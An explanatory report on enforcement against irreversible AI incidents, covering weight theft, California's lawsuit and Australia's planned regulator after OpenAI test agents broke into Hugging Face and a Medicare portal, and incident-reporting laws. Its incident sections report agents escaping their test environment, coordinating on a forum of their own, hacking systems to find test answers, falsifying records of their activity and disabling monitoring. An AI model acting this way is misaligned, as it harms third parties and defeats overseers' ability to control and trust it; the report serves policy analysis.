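# Enforcement and deterrence for AI incidents that cannot be remedied

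## What makes an AI incident irremediable and who can act on it

An irremediable breach is a violation of law whose effects the violator cannot reverse. Everyday regulation mostly deals with remediable breaches. A shop that forgot a safety notice can put one up, a carmaker can recall faulty cars, and authorities often treat firms leniently if they act promptly. After some AI incidents, there is no equivalent remedy for an authority to request.

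Two hypothetical cases and one real one show how an AI incident can be impossible to remedy. In the first, an employee of an AI company copies the files that make up its best model onto a private machine, and further copies spread from there. The company can fire the employee and tighten its security, but it cannot get the copies back. In the second, a company's testers discover that an important safeguard fails, but the company leaves this out of its report to a regulator, who relies on the report and lets the model's release go ahead. If the company corrects the report a year later, the regulator has still lost a year in which it could have acted. In the real case, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced on July 16, 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later the developer OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the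 attack, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount in *AISN #78* (2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The intrusion had already happened by then, and OpenAI could not undo it.

### Harm, control and time

Death is the clearest example of irreversible harm. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character AI for negligence after her son, who had become emotionally attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) covers this case and more than a thousand others to study how companies, victims and governments respond to AI incidents. If Garcia won, a court could award money and might order changes to the product, but neither would reverse the death.

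A developer whose model weights are copied loses control over how the model is used. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training and that make up the finished model. A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on machines it controls, so it can monitor how customers use the model and close abusive accounts, as Anthropic did after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, alter the weights and remove the safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The article is about weights that developers publish on purpose, but the same applies to stolen copies. Returning or deleting a stolen copy doesn't reliably restore the developer's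 control, because the thief may have kept another.

A developer can lose control of a model's weights without any harm following, since stolen weights might sit unused for years. The developer is best placed to notice the theft but usually cannot see what happens to the copies. For that reason, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that governments respond as soon as someone steals the weights of a model that could seriously aid misuse, unless the developer can confirm containment. They argue that governments that wait for confirmed harm risk learning of the problem only after it has spread.

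Concealing a flaw in an AI system deprives regulators of time and information. Suppose a regulator must choose between allowing a release now and holding it for three months while testers investigate a suspected flaw. If nobody can undo the release, the delay has a value beyond any harm it postpones, because the regulator can still refuse once the results are in. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher called this the quasi-option value in 1974, in work on environmental damage, and Gomez and colleagues use it to justify treating an AI incident as severe until someone has ruled out irreversible harm. A developer that hides the flaw removes this option without the regulator knowing it existed. If the developer discloses the flaw after the release, the regulator can recover some of the information, though the server logs may be gone by then, but it can no longer refuse the release.

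Few incidents are irreversible through and through. Gomez and colleagues split recovery into four questions:

- Can anyone halt the process that does the damage?
- Can the responsible company regain the ability to direct the system or shut it down?
- Can engineers restore the weights and data to their earlier condition?
- Can society recover, for instance in its trust in institutions?

For each question, they score the share of the loss that no one can recover, from 0 (all of it is recoverable) to 1 (none of it is). An incident can score near 0 on halting the process and 1 on control. Their example of poisoned training data, false material that somebody plants for a model to learn from, scores differently from question to question. An operator can block the source, but removing the falsehoods already in the weights requires retraining, which may cost more than anyone will pay. Public trust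 may not return on any useful timescale.

One rule in this scheme fits stolen weights badly. If the company cannot regain control, the scheme assigns a 1 to both of the later questions, on the reasoning that nobody can restore a system they cannot direct. That is sensible for a runaway system, but after a theft the developer has full control of its own copy and none over the thief's, so the score depends on which copy is being assessed. An authority must also specify which copies it means. An order to close the security hole does nothing about the copies already stolen, but it may still be well worth making because the same security will protect the next model.

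The mixture matters legally because some laws let a violator avoid or reduce the penalty by curing a breach, which means correcting it within the time allowed after notice (the cure period). In the hidden-failure case, the company could file a true report within a week of being caught, but the real damage is the lost year. Statutes use different tests to decide whether such a report counts as a cure.

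Legislators have mostly not treated irreversibility as a separate issue. The EU's AI Act includes "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure in its definition of a serious incident, but does not use the word "irreversible" in the parts on health, fundamental rights, property or the environment (text reproduced in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not mention reversibility at all, according to Gomez and colleagues, and New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. An authority that thinks permanence should count against a violator will usually have to argue it under another heading, such as severity.

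### Who can act, and with what

Enforcement requires a breach of a legal duty, and a terrible incident does not always involve one. California's SB 53, for example, covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues' *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the law's threshold as more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. Under the penalty clause in the California Legislature's *California Statutes* (2025), a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own published safety framework. The clause does not penalize a developer for having its model weights stolen, so the state's Attorney General, who alone can sue under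 it, would have to show that the developer broke its own security promises or failed to report the theft.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can win a civil penalty, which a violator pays to the state without a criminal conviction. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. State attorneys general also enforce general consumer-protection laws, which typically let them ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.

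The European Commission's AI Office is the main enforcer in the EU for the most capable models. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's Attorney General would have to prove several hundred separate violations to reach a comparable sum.

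National authorities enforce the AI Act against most other AI systems. The AI Office keeps those that a model's own provider builds on it, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which also describes the office's first formal requests for information, in late August. Whether the office can do much more than ask is less clear. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers arrived, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, a figure that appears in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

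Sector regulators were dealing with AI before any of these laws existed. Xiao and colleagues give two examples. Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition without proper authorization, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Depending on the statute, a regulator may also be able to seek disgorgement, which requires a company to give up the profits of unlawful conduct, or a deletion order, which requires it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and the models it built from them.

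This route is weak because a sector regulator often reaches the firm that used the AI but not the firm that made it. A bank's supervisor can discipline the bank, but the bank may have had no way to know about a flaw the developer created, and the developer may not have known how the bank would use the model. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulation should extend along this supply chain. They say that reviewing conduct after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk once AI systems act without human approval, because the people the regulator holds to account could neither foresee nor control what the system did. Their argument is stronger where the harm is permanent, because the review cannot remedy even the case that prompted it.

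Prosecutors can seek prison terms for individuals and convictions for companies. In one case that Xiao and colleagues cite, police arrested a Massachusetts man for cyberstalking after he used AI tools to make fake nude images and impersonate his victim. Charging a developer rather than a user raises harder questions about who knew what. Prosecutors may settle for a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge and later drop it if the company meets set conditions. Companies can often get better terms by self-reporting a breach before the authority finds it.

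Schwab and colleagues examined laws, official guidance and strategies in twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. They count the EU as one. Eleven of the twenty have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's, the AI Office, has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the capabilities and safeguards of frontier models, but it has no statutory mandate and can test only the models that companies choose to submit. If it found a dangerous flaw, it could publish the finding but could not make the developer change the model.

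This result is narrow, because British and Japanese prosecutors and privacy regulators can still act once somebody has broken the laws they enforce. But neither country has a testing body that can issue an order after a bad test result, before anyone is hurt. When damage cannot be repaired, an order would do the most good at that stage. Schwab and colleagues also acknowledge that they recorded powers as the legal texts set them out, without checking whether each body has the staff to use them. This probably makes the AI Office look stronger than it is.

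### What is left for a sanction to do

When harm cannot be repaired, a sanction can still compensate victims, prevent a repeat, or deter others. A civil penalty goes to the state, so victims normally need a lawsuit or settlement to be compensated. A developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for the full harm it causes, and liability beyond what it can pay does not deter it. An injunction can stop a company from repeating its conduct, but it does not bind strangers who already have the model's weights. Specific deterrence is a sanction's effect on the later conduct of the party that received it, and general deterrence is its effect on everyone else who could commit the same violation. When a breach is irremediable, much of a sanction's value has to come from general deterrence, which is also the hardest effect to observe.

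Most AI incidents do not lead to any sanction. Xiao and colleagues took 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI controversies, and recorded what followed each one, which could include several responses.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
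| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or similar penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

Regulators and other government bodies were involved in 101 of the 114 penalties. Companies mostly responded with statements, issuing them in 489 cases and paying compensation in 53.

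The order of the lower rows could easily be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, sorted the incidents and agreed with human coders on the type of response 87 percent of the time. A 13 percent error rate is large next to categories that cover 4 or 6 percent of incidents, though it is too small to explain the gap between statements and penalties. The repository also relies mainly on news coverage, which will miss private settlements and unpublicized fixes, and many of the lawsuits were still pending. The study does not separate reversible harms from irreversible ones. Its incidents all entered the repository before December 2024, when neither SB 53 nor the AI Office's powers had taken effect, so the penalties it counts came almost entirely from older privacy, consumer and criminal law.

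## The OpenAI incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website and then into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own by taking actions on a computer. California sued OpenAI in November under laws that long predate AI. Australia announced plans for a new regulator and agreed to consider new offenses for future incidents. Its government has shown no sign of penalizing OpenAI for the June breach.

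### The attack on Hugging Face

Much of the public detail about the run-up comes from the complaint in California's lawsuit, so it is one side's account. As Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) relays it, partly from NBC News, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 because agents were searching for weaknesses inside their test environment. OpenAI thought the search was part of a test of the models' abilities and continued testing. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI repaired the system and restarted the tests three days later. In the meantime, some agents had set up a forum to coordinate with one another, and by July 9 they had regained internet access. California estimates that about 1,200 agents used the forum and about 700 of them took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between July 9 and July 16.

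An alert about hacking is easy to dismiss during a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI can argue that its June 27 decision was an honest misreading. The state can reply that such a test needs closer monitoring than any other.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on July 16 that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source. It had been testing the upper limit of their abilities without some of the usual safeguards, and they had gone into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. OpenAI said its security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but The Record considered it unclear whether the company would have identified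 the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI could correct a good deal afterwards. It shut down the unreleased model involved and cut off researchers' access to it, reported the software flaws that the agents had exploited to the vendor, and accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls. It also found that the agents had used four accounts on other services, and promised to notify the services' owners. At Hugging Face, the agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, which programs use to log in to one another. Hugging Face could replace the credentials quickly, but it could not undo the agents' access to the datasets or recover the two weeks that, according to California, its security team spent on repairs. The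 permanent loss was probably small, because OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face for those two weeks and the agents were looking for test answers.

OpenAI's repairs to the test environment may have failed. California alleges that another agent, tied to an internal model, escaped during a training session on September 20. On September 25, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. The state says the pause lasted five days and work had resumed by October 1. If a court accepts the allegation about the escape, it will help the state's request for an injunction, because it will show that the company's own corrections failed at least once.

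### The Medicare breach

The Australian breach happened earlier but became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on November 23. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) adds the dates when OpenAI found the breach and when the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, heard of it.

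| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | An agent researching medical spending gets into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| August 11 | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing past tests |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
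| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw, and the agency notifies the Signals Directorate |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach. By its own account, it did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, and it then knew for 30 days before telling anyone in Australia. A law requiring a report within three days of discovery could have removed most of the 30-day delay, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days. After the email, the Australian government took about nine more days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

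If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach when it happened, it would also have had three weeks' warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. It might have misread that evidence too, as the state says it misread the June 27 alert, but a completed break-in at a foreign government's website would have been much harder to explain as part of a test.

The direct harm was small. The portal mostly serves researchers who want aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The responsible minister asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected government site. Australia could fix the weakness, as OpenAI could fix its test environment, but it could not undo the months in which Services Australia ran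 the portal without knowing that an outsider had found a way in.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had waited to give notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but conceded that it should have done so even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The original reasoning has some merit, since early accounts of an intrusion are often wrong, and even OpenAI and Hugging Face first described the July attack differently. But the agency needed very few facts to start checking its own portal. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, which makes the company's decision about when to send it even more important.

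Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Anthropic had found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems, so it had not had to notify the government.

OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately, and it is searching records of its tests back to November 2025. By October it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day on the search. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how far back and how thoroughly OpenAI searches. In September, Marles described the agents' contact with other Australian government sites as entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed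 that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state sites.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and issued a subpoena on September 30. The state says OpenAI responded with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed and did not supply the requested documents. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes the responses as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI points out that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organizations affected. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the published reports may not contain what the state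 requested.

Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court, and the state can name up to 100 more defendants later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

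A public nuisance claim fits the state's purpose because it addresses a continuing danger. The July intrusion is over, but OpenAI still trains and tests models, and a court can regulate that work.

IBTimes UK and other outlets report no claim based on SB 53, California's frontier AI law, although the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over the breach of another statute. SB 53 does not fit the incident well, because its duty to report a loss of control covers only cases that kill or injure someone. Its penalty for departing from a published safety framework might fit better, but Bonta would struggle to prove a departure without the company's internal documents.

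The state is asking for several things:

- injunctions, which according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) would force OpenAI to put in place monitoring systems and secure test environments
- the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition
- disgorgement of profits from the alleged misconduct
- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53.

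Disgorgement may be the hardest to apply. An internal test that goes wrong brings in no obvious revenue, so the state would probably have to trace profits to misleading assurances about safety, or to the time OpenAI saved by testing with too few precautions.

The most quoted number in the case is the 80-odd times that OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. According to the state, the company gave this figure to the attorney general's office but had told the public about only 27 of the incidents. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound comparable. IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The other incidents could range from an agent opening a web page it was not supposed to open to something as serious as the Medicare incident. OpenAI may have concealed the unpublished incidents,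 still been reviewing them, or not considered them worth publishing. Bonta does not know how serious they were or why the two figures differ. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI has told it little else.

The state relies heavily on OpenAI's own words to argue that the company should have expected trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta noted that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring,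 and a later research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A company that publishes its failures gives an attorney general material for a lawsuit, so other developers may decide to publish less. The state can answer that it is suing partly because OpenAI disclosed too little, and that its investigation would have uncovered the documents anyway. That answer works only where there is an investigation, and nobody in Australia was investigating the Medicare portal until OpenAI's email arrived.

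OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News in a statement that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have, which supports the factual part of his reply. The reply is weaker as a legal defense. The deception claim concerns what OpenAI said about its own testing, and other companies' accidents have no bearing on whether those statements were true. The argument could even hurt OpenAI on the nuisance claim, because OpenAI could have planned for a danger that every major developer has identified. The reply is stronger on the question of remedy. If the whole industry tests models in similar ways, an injunction against one company leaves most of the risk in place and slows only that company down.

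No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

Other states have asked questions without suing over the attack. Fifteen attorneys general, Alabama's and Texas's among them, wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), they told the company to preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The letter cannot compel OpenAI to stop anything, but its demand about records may still matter, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning will struggle to claim that the loss was innocent. The Pennsylvania announcement also says that OpenAI "released"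 the model in July, but the model was being tested internally, so a law that covers only released products would not cover the incident.

### Australia's plan

On November 10, Albanese's government announced that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. It plans an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report incidents to the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Companies would also have to publish their safety frameworks and keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти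 з ШІ*, which cites The Guardian.

The duty to notify would change the most. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell anyone about a breach by their agents, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so. Australia already requires firms to disclose intrusions within 72 hours, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE. Such a rule is little help when only the developer of the intruding agent knows about the intrusion.

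The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but several, including those on criminal law, commit it only to considering a change. Agencies are to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate "failure to prevent" offense, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The government expected to give details of its AI standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce them in parliament in 2027.

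The proposed offense addresses a difficulty with the existing ones. Unauthorized access to restricted data is already a federal crime in Australia, but a prosecutor must prove intention or knowledge. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that an AI agent can have neither because it has no legal personality. The prosecutor would need to prove that the company had the required state of mind, which is very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, still thought that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company".

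Albanese had promised in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November the federal police had not opened a criminal investigation. They explained that nobody had formally reported a crime, and said they saw no need for further action at that stage. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly automated news summary, states that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. It seems right about the consequences, but its claim that the agent broke no law goes too far, because no investigator or court has tested it. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because no current law was broken, he did not answer directly.

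If parliament does create new offenses, they will almost certainly not cover OpenAI's conduct in June. Criminal laws normally apply only to acts committed after they take effect, because people cannot obey a rule that does not yet exist, and because a government free to criminalize past acts could choose its targets before writing the law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds Australia, contains this rule. Australia's constitution, unlike that of the US, does not ban retrospective criminal laws, and in 1991 the High Court upheld one on war crimes. But that law dealt with atrocities of the Second World War, and a government would struggle to justify the same step over a breach that its own prime minister called minor. A retrospective offense also could not have deterred the original act, because nobody had proposed the penalty when OpenAI acted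 in June.

A reporting duty could cover some earlier breaches without being retrospective. OpenAI is still searching its old records, and other developers may do the same. If parliament ties the duty to the day a company discovers a breach, the law could cover a 2026 intrusion discovered after the law takes effect, because the punishable act would be the later failure to report it. HeadTopics reports that companies which report on time can expect some protection from penalties. That protection would matter a great deal for old breaches, since a company could avoid having to report them by ending its search.

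### Suing now or legislating for next time

Unlike Australia's approach, California's can impose legal consequences for what OpenAI has already done. It can also produce evidence, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other and a judge can punish a refusal. Bonta may yet learn what the 80 incidents were. Australia has the Signals Directorate's forensic work on Australian systems, but it depends largely on what OpenAI volunteers about what happened inside the company. Knowing how loss of control usually happens would help a government write good rules about it.

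Suing has a weakness, which is that old law may not fit. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of its dangers. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought the state was extending the doctrine too far by applying it to the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's case differs from both because its agents allegedly entered other people's systems directly, but Bonta must still persuade a court that the risk from testing is itself a public nuisance. That could take years, and until then other developers can only guess what precautions the law requires. A settlement could leave that question unresolved permanently.

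Legislation can set rules for every developer in advance, which also addresses OpenAI's objection to being singled out. Australia had other reasons to prefer legislation over prosecution, since the harm was slight, the existing offenses were a poor match, and the company is based abroad. The government was also in dispute with the Trump administration over Australia's regulation of American technology firms, though Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told Reuters that Canberra seemed willing to risk a backlash. Losing a weak case would have left Australia worse off than not prosecuting, because developers would then have had a ruling in their favor.

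California's experience is a warning about this route, however. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but Bonta went to court on two older and much broader grounds. Legislators write specific duties around the incidents they can imagine, and in 2025 few imagined that hundreds of agents would leave a test to look for the answers. An Australian law modeled closely on the Medicare breach could similarly fail to cover the next incident. Broad laws like those Bonta used are therefore useful, even with small penalties and uncertain reach.

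Responding only with legislation also means that developers face little penalty for the first incident of each new kind. OpenAI is spending about $15 million a month to search old records, and its executives had to apologize in public, but it chose that spending itself and could reduce it. Another developer could reasonably conclude that an unfamiliar kind of breach leads to an apology in Australia and a lawsuit in California.

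Governments can combine approaches. California could amend SB 53 while its lawsuit proceeds, and the Australian police could still take further action, having ruled it out only "at this stage". Australia's law has not changed since June, so if another company's agent broke into a government portal in December 2026, the company could still decide whether and when to tell anyone.

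## How regulators learn of a failure and what reporting laws miss

Australia is planning a reporting duty because it had none when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. California and the EU already had reporting laws then, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The laws differ in how fast a developer must report and to whom, but most of all in which events count. California requires a developer to report the theft of its model weights only if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

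### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
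- Harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

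Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened. Read literally, the law would not require a developer to warn anyone that a terrorist group had its model weights and was preparing a first attack.

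The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that SB 53 does not authorize the emergency office to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The public cannot request the reports, because the legislature found that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Starting in January 2027, the public will get an anonymized yearly summary instead.

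SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model but had less revenue than that would have to report an incident, but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

The Hugging Face attack fell outside the law, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained in July. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception category comes close, because some of the agents falsified records of their own activity. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category and only to tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing hacking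 ability, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. OpenAI could better argue that the deception did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the category also requires. LawAI thinks no developer can judge this with confidence, and a developer in doubt can usually defend a decision not to report.

SB 53 also covers only incidents that involve a frontier model. Public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack was above the law's computing threshold. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will increasingly fall below the threshold.

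In New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the RAISE Act repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a much shorter deadline than California's, requiring a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The "reasonably believe" test stops a developer from gaining time by delaying its conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them to the attorney general. The shorter deadline would have made no difference to the Hugging Face attack, because this law would not have required anyone to report it either.

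### The EU's definition

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
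- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition does not mention model weights or hacking. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that the drafters wrote it for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models after ChatGPT's release. In the Act's terms, a model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a setup built around a model for a particular use, such as screening job applicants. A definition based on injuries and violated rights suits a screening tool, because the tool's harm falls on the people it screens. But a model can become dangerous before anyone builds a product on it, such as when a thief copies the weights or the model escapes its test environment.

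A theft of model weights does not obviously fit any of the four categories. Herbosch finds that only harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, but "property" in this definition seems to mean physical objects.

The European Commission's guidelines try to close the gap by interpreting "serious incidents" to cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of weights out of secure storage. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the Act, takes the same approach and adds deadlines. OpenAI has signed it.

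| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only suspects that the model was reasonably likely to be the cause. Irreversible disruptions have the shortest deadline, two days, but a company may not know by then whether a disruption is irreversible, so it would be safer to report any serious one within that time. Deaths have a ten-day deadline, although death is always irreversible. Disruptions probably have the shorter deadline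 because a quick government response could still achieve more, such as containing a spreading outage.

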